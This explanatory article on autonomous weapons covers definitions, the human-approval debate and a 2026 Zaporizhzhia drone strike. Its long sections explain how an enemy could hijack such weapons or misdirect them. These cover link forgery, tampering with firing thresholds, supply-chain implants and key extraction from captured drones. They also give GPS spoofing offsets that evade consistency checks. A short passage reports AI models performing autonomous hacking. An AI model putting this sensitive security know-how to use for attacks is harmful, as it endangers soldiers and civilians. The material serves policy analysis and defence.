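# Autonomous weapons without human approval: hacking, spoofing and the judgement of intent

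## What is a weapon without a human in the loop, and what is said against it?

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Warships have carried radar-guided guns that shoot down incoming missiles on their own since the 1970s, and some definitions include landmines. Newer autonomous weapons include small, cheap drones with a camera and a computer that can recognise a truck, a fuel tank or a person. Armies at war have begun to send these drones out with nobody at the controls.

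People object to these weapons on many grounds, including the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for what the weapons do. One of the more practical objections is that an enemy can take over or deceive such a weapon, and that it judges human intent too poorly to decide whom to shoot, so a person should have to approve each attack. What this requirement would forbid depends on the definition of an autonomous weapon, which governments have argued about for over a decade.

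### What counts as autonomous

The most quoted definition comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets US military policy. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can "select and engage targets" by itself after someone has switched it on, with no more input from an operator. Selecting means identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for attack, and engaging means attacking. If an operator has already selected the targets, the weapon is only semi-autonomous, however sophisticated its guidance. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not. A drone sent to hit whatever tanks of a certain model it finds in a valley is therefore autonomous, because the operator has not selected the targets.

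Some cases are hard to classify under this definition. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether a person selected those tanks.

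The International Committee of the Red Cross uses nearly the same test, a weapon that selects and applies force to a target without human intervention. According to the Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, the committee explains that the person using such a weapon neither picks the particular target nor knows exactly what it will hit, or when and where. The committee thus emphasises the user's ignorance, while the US wording emphasises the weapon's capacity. A weapon can be capable of acting alone even when its user still approves each target. Anduril, an American arms company, makes a drone called the Altius that can carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final call on each target. Just Security concludes that a weapon's status depends partly on the choice to let it act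 alone.

States have not agreed on a binding definition of autonomous weapons, partly because the term is hard to define and partly because they have interests at stake. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that a broad definition covers missiles that home in on radar, missile-defence systems and landmines, all of which have existed for decades. Governments that own these weapons have a reason to prefer a narrower definition. British doctrine of 2017 reserved "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". The same document declared that the United Kingdom had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them, which committed it to little under such a demanding definition.

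A definition can also settle the moral question in advance. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed in 2022 that a weapon counts as autonomous only if it can change its own internal states, and perhaps the rules that govern those changes, while in use. Lundgren and Wood reply that nobody could test such a system well enough to satisfy the law on new weapons, so accepting the definition means accepting a ban. Their reply seems right about a weapon that rewrites its own rules, but too hasty about one that changes only its internal states, since any guided missile does that as it flies.

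In 2026, governments came closer to agreeing on what a lethal autonomous weapon is. An expert group meeting in Geneva adopted a report by consensus in September. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair listed a shared "characterization" of these weapons among the results when presenting the report. Lundgren and Wood find the wording too broad, because a system built to hit only equipment can still kill people with falling debris. Anews reported that in November the parent conference gave the experts two more years and did not decide whether their text will be legally binding.

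### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers also sort weapons by where a person stands in the "loop" of finding, choosing and attacking a target. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. A remotely piloted drone, for example, releases a weapon only when its pilot gives the command. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A warship's close-in gun can work this way. The crew sets the criteria, the radar finds an incoming missile, and the gun fires unless a sailor intervenes in the seconds available. With the human out of the loop, the weapon attacks without a person approving the attack or watching to stop it. An example is the Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s. It is a loitering munition, a flying warhead that waits over an area for a target. It searches for enemy radar emissions and dives on their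 source.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these three arrangements to the semi-autonomous, human-supervised and fully autonomous weapons of US policy, but the directive itself treats supervised weapons as one kind of autonomous weapon. Requiring human approval for each attack would therefore rule out the ship's gun as well as the Harpy, and people who argue for that requirement need to say whether they intend this.

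"In the loop" can also describe very limited human control. Russian and Ukrainian crews now routinely use what soldiers call last-mile autonomy. An operator finds and marks a target, and software steers the drone through the final seconds, even after jamming has cut the radio link. A person has approved that attack, but once the link is cut, nobody can call it off if a child walks into view.

### One attack, step by step

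On 6 July 2026, about six small Russian drones flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city then 14 kilometres from the front. They had no radio link to their operators. One missed its target, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there, killing three. Ukrainian investigators took the wreckage apart, so the case shows fairly well how such an attack works.

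The weapon first senses its surroundings, here through a video camera, and then navigates. Many weapons find their position from timed satellite signals, such as GPS. These drones carried stored images of the terrain, and Ukrainian intelligence has described how a similar Russian drone, the V2U, compares such images with the live view from its camera. In the next step, detection, software marks something in the picture as a possible object of interest. Classification then assigns the object to a category. International Business Times Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* describes training on thousands of images to recognise broad categories such as "military truck" or "person". In the Zaporizhzhia case the category was most likely propane tanks.

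A classifier normally gives a score along with its label, and the rule for firing uses both. A typical rule is to attack if the label is on the permitted list, the score exceeds a set threshold, and the object is inside a set area. For a drone of this kind, firing means diving at the object and exploding. Raising the threshold means fewer attacks on the wrong things but more real targets left alone. The weapon doesn't judge which error is worse, so whoever writes the rule before launch has to make that choice.

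| Step | Where a person could step in | Where an enemy could interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | An operator watches the same picture | Blinding the camera; decoys |
| Navigation | A planner sets the area; an operator turns the weapon back | Jammed or counterfeit satellite signals; altered maps |
| Detection | An operator checks what the software has marked | Camouflage; decoys |
| Classification | An operator confirms or rejects the label | Objects altered to mislead the model; corrupted training data |
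| Rule for firing | A commander sets the rule; an approver says yes or no to this attack | Altered software or mission data |
| Firing | A supervisor aborts | Blocked or forged commands |

Human approval in the strict sense happens at one point, after a target is labelled and before the weapon fires. The commander's choices before launch also matter, but they cover a whole class of attacks that nobody has yet seen. By the time an approver looks at the screen, an enemy has had the chance to interfere with four earlier steps, and the picture on the screen may be false. Every intervention after launch also needs a working link to the weapon, which the people who launched the Zaporizhzhia drones did not have.

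### The argument

Laid out in order, the case against letting weapons attack without approval runs as follows.

1. An enemy can take over or deceive an autonomous weapon.
2. An autonomous weapon cannot judge human intent as the law of war and common decency require.
3. A person who had to approve each attack would prevent enough of the resulting harm.
4. Therefore such weapons should not fire without a person's approval.

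Interference and misjudged intent are separate dangers, so someone who thinks engineers will solve one can still be persuaded by the other. An argument from either danger also needs the claim about human approval to reach the conclusion.

Hardly anyone disputes that enemies can interfere with autonomous weapons. The Federation of American Scientists noted in 2012, when the US directive first appeared, that it named enemy cyber attacks and infiltration of the industrial supply chain among the causes of failure. But an enemy can also fool a pilot or a soldier with a rifle, so this counts against autonomy in particular only if interference is more likely, or does more damage, when nobody approves the attack. It could plausibly do more damage because one fault or attack affects every weapon that runs the same software, whereas a hundred pilots will seldom all make the same mistake at once.

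The claim about intent covers fewer weapons than the conclusion does. It applies to weapons that attack people, who may be fighting, fleeing, surrendering or just standing nearby, but not to guns that shoot at missiles, which don't have to judge anyone's intent. A defender of the argument can exempt such guns or oppose them because of interference alone. The second option seems harder, since a crew has so little time to approve anything.

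The case for human approval depends mostly on whether approvers would prevent enough harm to outweigh the harm that comes from requiring them, including the deaths of sailors while someone is deciding and the attacks that fail because jamming has cut the link. Some governments go further and claim that the machine will do better than the human. The US government argued in a 2018 paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, that automated functions can let weapons strike "more accurately and with less risk of collateral damage". A Russian delegate made a similar claim in Geneva in September 2026. Both governments want to keep these weapons lawful, and these claims are assertions, not measurements. If they were true of attacks on people, though, the case for requiring approval would lose most of its force.

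### Takeover and deception

The US directive lists enemy cyber-attack, infiltration of the supply chain, jamming, spoofing and decoys together as causes of weapon failure, but separating them makes the argument clearer. In a takeover, an enemy gains the power to command the weapon or to alter its software or mission data. In a deception, the weapon works as designed, but on false input that the enemy supplies. Spoofing and decoys are both forms of deception. Spoofing means sending counterfeit signals that a receiver or sensor accepts as real. Jamming, which drowns out a signal so that nobody can receive it, is strictly neither takeover nor deception, though what a weapon does after losing a signal can matter as much as what it does with a false one.

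An enemy who takes over a weapon's software can in principle change its rule for firing and turn it on its owners, while one who can only deceive the weapon has to work within the existing rule. For example, a drone trained to attack propane tanks will attack what looks like a propane tank, which is still dangerous if the enemy can choose where to put the lookalike.

Takeover and deception also require different defences. Encryption and checks on who is sending a command make takeover harder, but they don't stop a decoy from fooling the camera. Removing the radio, as on the drones at Zaporizhzhia, prevents anyone from sending commands in flight, but the camera remains as easy to fool and the software is still open to tampering by anyone who reaches it before launch. The computers on those drones were also unencrypted, so the Ukrainians who recovered them could read which objects the software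 had learnt to attack, which would be useful to someone planning a deception.

Human approval helps more against attacks that deceive the weapon than against attacks that take control of it. A person may notice that a tank is made of rubber, or that a missile battery seems out of place in a school playground. But an enemy who has captured the channel that carries the approvals can forge them. A few attacks fall between these two categories. An enemy who corrupts the images used to train a model, which specialists call poisoning, never commands the weapon but does shape its software.

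### What is in use in late 2026

The best-documented autonomous weapons are old defensive ones, such as the ships' guns, and a few munitions like the Harpy that home on radar. Last-mile guidance is also common. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, but it did not give the starting number. It added that a human decides whether to use the technology. Drones that pick their own targets on a battlefield are much less well documented.

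The most cited case is Libya. A 2021 United Nations report described the Libyan government's use of the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, against supply convoys and retreating fighters, with no data link between the operator and the munition. Some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous. Its maker, STM, disputes this and says a human operator carries out its precision strikes. The lack of a data link meant that nobody could call the drone back, but it does not settle whether the drone was fully autonomous, because an operator might have marked the target beforehand, as Ukrainian and Russian crews do every day.

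A second claim is that ten quadcopters killed two Russian soldiers in a test near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, in about 2024, after flying to the front with instructions to destroy whatever they met. *New Scientist* reported this in June 2026, and the Bulgarian article *Украински AI* repeats the account. The source is the drones' manufacturer, who may well be telling the truth but has a commercial interest in the story. He is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones and thinks Ukraine should drop its rule against fully autonomous targeting in the final phase.

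The evidence from Zaporizhzhia is stronger because there are physical remains. Investigators found cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator. Two of the drones also contained an Nvidia minicomputer holding terrain images and the code that specified what to attack. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, told the *New York Times* that these were the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. However, the people who examined the wreckage were mostly Ukrainian officers and officials, and Ukraine is a party to the war. *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian wire report published by Tu.no, therefore presents the finding as Ukraine's view. The deaths also don't illustrate either half of the argument very well, because no one has reported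 that the drone was hacked or deceived, and it killed civilians after missing a petrol station, not after mistaking them for soldiers.

NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that a Pentagon official said in 2026 that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". The same article reports that, according to a revised targeting doctrine approved in April, future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems".

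Outsiders have trouble checking any such statement. The Hindustan Times observes that a drone that follows an operator's choice and one that makes its own can share the same airframe, camera and computer, and differ only in software and in whether a person made the final decision. Investigators at Zaporizhzhia could tell which kind they had because its makers had left the computer unencrypted.

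## How could an enemy take control of one?

To take control of an autonomous weapon, an enemy has to get it to accept an order, a program or a list of targets that its owner never gave it. The enemy could do this through the radio link, the operators' computers, the files that crews load before launch, the suppliers of parts and software, or a weapon it recovers after it comes down. A forged order to abort would only disable the weapon, but a rewritten target list would let the enemy choose what it attacks.

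| Way in | What the attacker needs | What it could yield | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command link | A transmitter in range, and the secret key unless the link has none | Any order the weapon accepts by radio | Encryption and authentication |
| Control station | A foothold on the operators' computers or network | The operators' own powers over every weapon they command | Access controls, separate networks, monitoring |
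| Mission data and updates | Access to the files or to the device that loads them | New targets, areas or rules for firing | Signed software and signed data |
| Supply chain | A supplier's computers, or an accomplice who works there | Hidden code or parts in every copy | Inspection and testing |
| Captured weapon | The wreckage, and time | Keys, software and target lists | Tamper resistance; a different key in each weapon |

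### The command link

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Authentication lets the receiver check that a message came from someone with the key and that nobody altered it on the way. A weapon needs authentication more than encryption, because an enemy who can forge its orders is much more dangerous than one who can only read them.

In a common arrangement, the operator's computer and the weapon share a secret key, *k*. For each order *m*, the computer adds a counter *n*, which goes up by one every time, and calculates a short tag *t* = F(*k*, *n*, *m*). It transmits *n*, *m* and *t*. The weapon repeats the calculation and obeys only if its result matches *t* and the counter is higher than the last one it accepted. Without *k*, an attacker can do little better than guess the tag, and each guess at a 128-bit tag has one chance in 2^128 (about 3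 × 10^38) of being right. The counter prevents replay attacks, in which an enemy records a genuine order and transmits it again later.

Attackers usually look for a way around a link's cryptography instead of trying to break it. They steal the key, look for a mistake in the program that reads the messages, or find a link on which nobody turned the protection on. The best-known military example involved an unprotected link. In December 2009 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that militants in Iraq had been watching live video from American Predator drones with a program that cost about $26. US troops had found the recordings on a captured militant's laptop. The drones were sending their video unencrypted, a weakness that American officials had known about since the 1990s. There was no evidence that the militants ever controlled an aircraft.

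More recent evidence about military radio links is worrying but vague. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), who checks whether American weapons work in realistic conditions, reported that "relatively simple RF-enabled cyberattacks", which get in by radio, caused critical disruptions to missions in fiscal 2023. A year earlier, DOT&E had called such threats new and serious, and had admitted that shortages of people and resources limited the Pentagon's ability to test its defences against imitation state attackers. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says that by fiscal 2025 its staff were running events on transponders and on tactical data links, the radio networks military units use to exchange information. None of this shows that an attacker took control of a weapon, since an attack can disrupt a mission without giving the attacker command of any system.

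Takeover by radio is routine only with commercial drones. Companies such as D-Fend Solutions, in Israel, sell counter-drone systems that detect a drone's radio signals, identify its make from them, and send commands that the drone accepts as its own pilot's. The defenders then land the drone where they want it. This appeals to police because nothing falls on a crowd. But the seller has to study each make's radio protocol before the system can imitate it, and imitation doesn't work against a properly authenticated link.

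Expensive drones don't always encrypt their commands. In 2016 Nils Rodday, who had studied the problem as a student in the Netherlands, showed that he could take over a kind of police quadcopter that cost tens of thousands of dollars. Its radio chip could encrypt commands, but the maker had left that function off because it slowed the drone's response.

Both armies in the war in Ukraine build attack drones from hobby parts. Many of these drones use ExpressLRS, an open-source radio system that hobbyists developed for model aircraft and racing drones. NCC Group, a British security company, reported in 2022 that someone who listened to an ExpressLRS transmitter could learn enough to take over the link. An armed drone with this radio has the same weakness as a hobby drone, so hijacking one would be little evidence that an enemy could hijack a cruise missile.

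### The control station

An attacker who gets onto the operators' computers can send orders without forging them, because the station adds a valid authentication tag to the attacker's orders as it does to the operators'. Even perfect encryption on the link wouldn't prevent this.

The best public evidence on hacking is *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. It reviews the work of Pentagon test teams who tried, with permission, to hack American weapon systems under development between 2012 and 2017. Nearly all the major systems that went through operational testing had weaknesses serious enough to threaten a mission. One team made a message appear on users' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. Another took over the operators' terminals, saw the operators' screens in real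 time, and could manipulate the system. A two-person team got into a system within an hour and had full control of it within a day.

These attacks took little skill. Several systems ran commercial or open-source software with its default password, which the testers looked up on the internet. On another, messages between internal components were unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's password and use it to log in. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A test official complained to GAO that such times are a poor measure of security, because a determined enemy has months or years and hardly cares whether a password takes hours or days to guess. That seems right, but it isn't reassuring, because testers can have much less time than such an enemy. One team, whose test was cut short, had only 41 hours with its system.

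The testers also often went unnoticed. One team worked inside a system for several weeks undetected, and another escaped notice even while deliberately making its activity obvious. When a team forced a system to restart, the operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal. On one system the intrusion alarm worked correctly but was always red, so people had stopped looking at it.

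These results may not describe weapons in service, because the systems were still in development and their makers had a chance to fix the faults before anyone fielded the weapons. GAO withheld the systems' names and warned that its examples do not apply to every weapon. Some systems did better. One kept out remote attackers satisfactorily, but not insiders or "near-siders", the Pentagon's term for people with physical access but no authorisation, such as a visitor on a tour of a warship.

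Programme officials told GAO that some of the tests were unrealistic, and several thought their weapons safer than other computers because they typically had no direct connection to the internet. GAO answered that attackers have other ways in, including a weapon's radio and radar receivers. Limits on the testing also made it less severe than a real attack could be. The testers mostly used basic to moderate techniques, and in some tests they were not allowed to attack a contractor's company network or go through classified networks, restrictions that a foreign intelligence service would not face.

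Control stations increasingly sit on large shared networks, and an attacker can start anywhere on them. The US Army's newest network, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), combines data from many military systems into a single picture for commanders and for soldiers with tablets. On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, a chief technology officer in the Army, signed an internal memo on the prototype. He found "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls, processes, and governance", as Pomerleau reports in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. Chiulli wrote that the Army could not control who saw what or see what users were doing. He also wrote, "we cannot verify that the software itself is secure", according to the Reuters reporter Mike Stone. He wanted the Army to treat the platform as "very high risk" because an enemy might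 gain lasting access undetected.

Anduril, which led the work, told Reuters (2025) that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that normal development had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir, a data company and one of Anduril's partners, said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. The Army said it had mitigated several of the risks. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Army chose Anduril's Lattice software to carry the network's data as it expands the network across the force.

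By August 2026 the platform combined more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Officials said that every application goes through code scans and technical reviews before use. During recent testing, the monitoring software detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically isolated it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. This is a clear improvement on a network whose managers could not see what users were doing. But these assurances come mostly from the Army, which is asking for $4 billion to continue the programme. Security measures also have to be practical for soldiers. Troops in moving vehicles could not keep typing long passwords in combat gloves, so commanders had the vendors redesign the software to require only one login. The vendors kept other checks running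 in the background, but a tablet that stays logged in is more useful to anyone who picks it up.

NGC2 is a network rather than a weapon, but its applications cover drone operations and planning. There is no public report of an enemy breaking into it. An intruder could mislead commanders about what is in a valley, and they would then send weapons to the wrong place even if the weapons themselves were secure.

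### Mission data and updates

A crew must load an autonomous weapon with maps, a search area, a list of permitted targets and a rule for firing. Because nobody approves each attack, these files contain nearly all the human judgement that guides the weapon, so they are the most valuable thing for an enemy to alter.

The alteration can be as small as one number. Suppose the rule tells the weapon to attack an object only if the classifier's score is at least 0.9. If an attacker changes 0.9 to 0.5, the weapon still flies normally and attacks real targets, but it also attacks objects it would previously have left alone. Wilson and Donnelly, in *Artificial Intelligence, Drones and Cyber Warfare* (2026), imagine a state doing something like this to a whole swarm, so that the drones attack civilian infrastructure. They don't demonstrate the attack, and they say little about how the attacker would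 get in, which is the hard part, since changing a threshold is easy once someone has access.

Digital signatures are the standard defence. The developer runs the file through a function that produces a short fingerprint, then signs the fingerprint with a private key that never leaves the developer's premises. The weapon carries a matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot make them. If an enemy changes 0.9 to 0.5 in the file, the fingerprint changes, the signature no longer matches, and the weapon rejects the file. This works very well if the developer guards the private key and the weapon checks everything it loads. If the weapon checks signatures on software but lets crews load unsigned target lists, an enemy can still tamper with the lists.

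Keeping the loading equipment off the internet helps, but van de Pol (2021), in *Weaponssecurity comply or explain*, a master's thesis on the cybersecurity of autonomous weapons, points out that attackers can still enter an isolated system through radios, radars and maintenance ports. Removable drives are another way in. In October 2011 *Wired* reported that a virus had infected computers at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, from which crews flew Predator and Reaper drones over Afghanistan and elsewhere. Crews used removable drives to carry map updates and mission videos between machines, and technicians suspected that the drives had spread the virus. The Air Force called it a nuisance, a common type that steals passwords, and said it had not affected flight controls. Nobody seems to have aimed the virus at the drones, but a deliberate attack could use the same route.

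An attacker may also get in by physically entering a military facility. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E sent teams on nine missions to test the physical security of such facilities. At several sites, the teams found weaknesses that could give an intruder access to the networks inside.

Software updates are needed to close security holes, but attackers can also use them to get in. *SoK* (Bulusu, 2025), a survey of attacks on drones, vehicles and industrial machines, notes that sending updates over the air makes it harder to know which software to trust. For weapons, the more common problem is that updates arrive late. One programme told GAO that it was supposed to install security fixes within 21 days of their release, but that fully testing a fix could take months. The delay is reasonable, because a bad update to an aircraft could kill its crew. Some deployed weapons can receive fixes only when they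 return to particular places. In one case, developers had corrected only one of 20 known vulnerabilities, and testers used the same holes again to take control.

### The supply chain

Signatures don't stop an attacker who gets in before the developer signs. If malicious code is already in the program, or in a component the developer bought, the developer unknowingly signs it and every weapon accepts it. Corrupted training images can arrive the same way. The attacker needs patience and either access to a supplier's network or an insider, but can then put a fault in every copy of the weapon at once. Such code could stay inactive through years of peacetime testing until a particular date, place or radio signal triggers it.

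An intelligence service can get altered equipment into an enemy's hands and keep the alteration secret until the day it chooses to use it. In September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, exploded within minutes of each other because Israeli intelligence had sold them to the group with explosives inside. But pagers are not weapons, and the alteration was physical rather than in code. There is no comparable public case involving a weapon's software.

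Defending against a bad supplier is harder than checking a signature. Buyers can scan source code, inspect samples of parts and watch for odd behaviour, but each method finds only some of what a careful enemy might hide. Until recently, US tests barely checked for this threat. None of the tests that GAO reviewed in 2018 covered counterfeit parts. In its 2026 report, DOT&E recommended cyber assessments of supply chains and of "software factories", the facilities where contractors and the military build their programs. It had already used an analysis of supply-chain security to help assess a new jamming pod for Navy aircraft, although the result is classified.

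### A captured weapon

Weapons that fly over enemy territory sometimes come down intact, and the enemy can then take them apart with no time limit. The target categories in the drones at Zaporizhzhia were readable because nobody had encrypted the drones' computers. Encryption would have made them harder to read, but not impossible. A weapon that starts up by itself must carry the key to its own files, so an enemy who has the hardware also has the key, although they must still get past any protection the designer has added.

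The usual barrier is a chip that holds the key and erases it when someone tries to open or probe the chip. Attackers have ways around such chips. Bulusu describes how briefly disturbing a chip's voltage or clock can make it skip an instruction, including a safety check. This takes laboratory equipment and skill, which an army that captures drones every week probably has.

The value of a captured drone to an enemy depends on how its owner assigns keys. If a thousand drones share the key *k* from the earlier example, whoever extracts it from one wreck can forge valid orders to the other 999. If each drone has its own key, the extracted key works only on the wreck it came from. Signed updates are safer still, because the wreck contains only the public key, which cannot be used to sign anything. Separate keys cost little money but need careful bookkeeping, which an army that loses drones by the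 thousand will be tempted to skip.

Even with separate keys, the enemy gets a copy of the software and can look for mistakes in the program that reads incoming messages. Any mistake it finds will be in the whole fleet until somebody installs a fix.

### The latest Pentagon tests

It is unclear whether American weapons have become harder to take over since 2018. In fiscal 2025 the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, assessed 12 systems for survivability and judged six survivable, two partially survivable and four not survivable. Hacking was the main reason for the failures. Over the previous nine years, DOT&E had found 40 of 132 systems survivable (30 per cent).

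Half is better than 30 per cent, but 12 systems are too few to establish a trend. If the true rate were still 30 per cent, a batch of 12 would contain six or more survivable systems about 12 per cent of the time by chance. The mix of systems also changes from year to year, and survivability covers attacks by missiles and jamming as well as hacking.

The public learns even less about individual weapons. The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile flies to a starting point by satellite navigation and then uses its own sensors to find its target, so it has much in common with an autonomous weapon. The Navy did a first round of cyber testing on it in May 2025 and planned a simulated enemy attack for the end of the year. DOT&E will give its conclusions in a classified report. It will not report on whether another anti-ship system, the Over-the-Horizon Weapon System, can be hacked, because it took that system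 off its list for operational testing in July 2025.

That removal was one of many. On 27 May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered the office to cut its staff and drop any functions that the law did not require (GAO, 2026). According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), 90 programmes left the list after the order, some because they had ended or merged with others. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* adds that the remaining staff told GAO of gaps in their expertise on electronic warfare, which covers jamming and other attacks by radio. GAO presents this as a risk and has not identified a flawed weapon that went undetected as a result. But the office is losing staff as weapons come to depend on more software, and it provided most of what the public knows about their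 security.

### AI systems as hackers

A shortage of skilled labour has long limited attacks on weapons. A state could assign a team to one missile for two years, but not to every missile, and a militia could not do even that. AI systems that find and exploit software faults by themselves reduce the need for that labour. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has found that newer models complete longer and harder hacking tasks on their own than earlier ones could.

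Defenders can use the same models to search their own code. They seem to have the advantage while a weapon is in development, because they have the source code and can fix faults before the weapon ships. Once it is in service, the advantage probably shifts to attackers, who need only one fault and can use it the day they find it. The defender has to write a fix, test it for months and then install it on every weapon, and AI does little to shorten the wait for a ship to return to port.

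The institute's tests use simulated targets and don't directly measure whether a model could take over a weapon. A model that can break into a simulated company network may fail against a missile's custom processor, for which it has no manual and no copy of the software. It also cannot put a transmitter within range or retrieve a wrecked weapon from a field. But much of what surrounds a weapon is ordinary computing, including the contractor's network, the planning laptop and the commercial software on the control station. If AI makes takeovers more common, it will probably do so through these systems.

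### Has anyone turned one on its owner?

There is no public case of an enemy seizing an armed autonomous weapon and turning it on its owner, and apparently none involving a remotely piloted military drone either. The only confirmed takeovers of military systems were by the Pentagon's own testers, who had permission. Confirmed takeovers outside test ranges have involved commercial and hobby equipment.

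The most famous claim concerns an American RQ-170, an unarmed surveillance drone that Iran displayed almost undamaged in December 2011. Iran said its electronic warfare unit had brought the aircraft down, and an Iranian engineer later told the *Christian Science Monitor* that they had cut its communications link and sent it false navigation signals. American officials blamed a malfunction. Even in the Iranian account, the false signals made the drone miscalculate its position but didn't give anyone the power to command it.

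The lack of known takeovers is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Autonomous weapons are new and still fairly rare, an army that lost control of one would have good reason to call it an accident, and an enemy with a working method would save it for when it mattered most. Another explanation is that taking control of a weapon is harder than the alternatives. An army can stop a drone without its cryptographic keys by shooting it down, jamming it or feeding its sensors false signals.

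## How can false navigation signals misdirect it?

Many drones and missiles steer by satellite navigation. The format of civil navigation signals is public, so an enemy can imitate them without a key, a password or access to the weapon. A weapon misdirected this way still carries out its genuine orders, but in the wrong place.

### How a receiver finds its position

Each navigation satellite broadcasts a coded signal that contains the satellite's position and the time the signal left. A receiver compares that time with the time of arrival and multiplies the difference by the speed of light to get a distance. Because the receiver's own clock is cheap and slightly wrong, the distance is off by an unknown amount, and engineers call it a pseudorange:

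ρᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + c(δ − δᵢ) + εᵢ

Here ρᵢ is the pseudorange to satellite *i*, x is the receiver's position, sᵢ is the satellite's position, and |x − sᵢ| is the true distance between them. The speed of light, c, is about 300 metres per microsecond. The receiver's clock is wrong by δ and the satellite's by δᵢ, and εᵢ covers small remaining errors, such as the delay as the signal crosses the atmosphere. The satellite broadcasts corrections for its own clock, which leaves four unknowns: the three coordinates of x, and δ. Signals from four satellites give the four equations needed to find them. With a fifth satellite, the receiver can check whether the pseudoranges agree, but it needs at least a sixth to work out which one is wrong and discard it.

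The real signals are so weak on arrival that a stronger false one easily overpowers them, as Taylor notes in *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (2025). Suppose an enemy sends strong copies of every signal, each two microseconds late. Every pseudorange grows by 600 metres, but the receiver corrects its clock to match and calculates the same position as before. To move the position, the enemy has to delay the signals by different amounts, which it can calculate by putting the false position into the equation. Psiaki and Humphreys, in *GNSS Spoofing and Detection*, call these calculations straightforward. The false pseudoranges all agree with one another, so the check with a fifth satellite does not detect them.

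If false signals make a drone's reported position drift east at 2 metres per second, its autopilot steers west at the same rate to stay on route. After five minutes, the drone is 600 metres west of where its software places it.

Jamming drowns out the navigation signals with noise. The receiver stops producing a position, so the weapon can at least detect the problem and switch to a backup. Under spoofing, the receiver may keep reporting what looks like a normal position. Armies often combine the two. Mediafax's *Rusia a găsit o modalitate de a direcționa dronele către Europa*, a Romanian summary of an article in the *Telegraph*, describes Russian transmitters that first jam a drone's receiver and then send it a strong false signal while it searches for a new one. A less noticeable method is to match the real signals, slowly overpower them and then shift the reported position, so that the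 receiver never loses its lock. But this requires the enemy to know where the receiver is.

### The Texas experiments

In June 2012 a team from the University of Texas used the quieter method on a real aircraft. At the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security, they flew a Hornet Mini at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. This is an unarmed helicopter drone about 1.5 metres long, of a kind police forces use. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes how it hovered on autopilot while the team's transmitter stood on a hilltop 620 metres away. The counterfeit signals captured its receiver at once. The team then made the drone's software calculate that it was rising, and the autopilot responded by diving. Todd Humphreys, who led the team, testified that a safety pilot took over when it was about three metres above the ground (House Committee on Homeland Security,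 *Using Unmanned Aerial Systems Within the Homeland*, 2013).

The drone had two protections that didn't help. Its receiver ran the standard check for pseudoranges that disagree, and the drone took its height from an altimeter rather than GPS. But the software that combined its sensor data still used the vertical speed from GPS, which was enough to produce the dive. A backup sensor is of limited use if the software still mixes in false data.

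Shepard and colleagues write that the drone in the trial was in its stock configuration. Rees (2012) reports in *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* that the drone's maker, Adaptive Flight, said all its products came with a mode for flying without GPS, and that this mode was off for the test. The trial therefore shows what can happen to a drone that relies on civil GPS, but not whether the maker's safeguard would have worked.

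The team also did not gain precise control. Shepard and colleagues found it hard to steer a drone by spoofing, though easy to make one crash. A spoofer that captures the receiver breaks the feedback loop the autopilot uses to correct itself, and must then make the corrections in its place. This requires knowing the drone's true position to within about a metre, in real time, and predicting how the autopilot will react.

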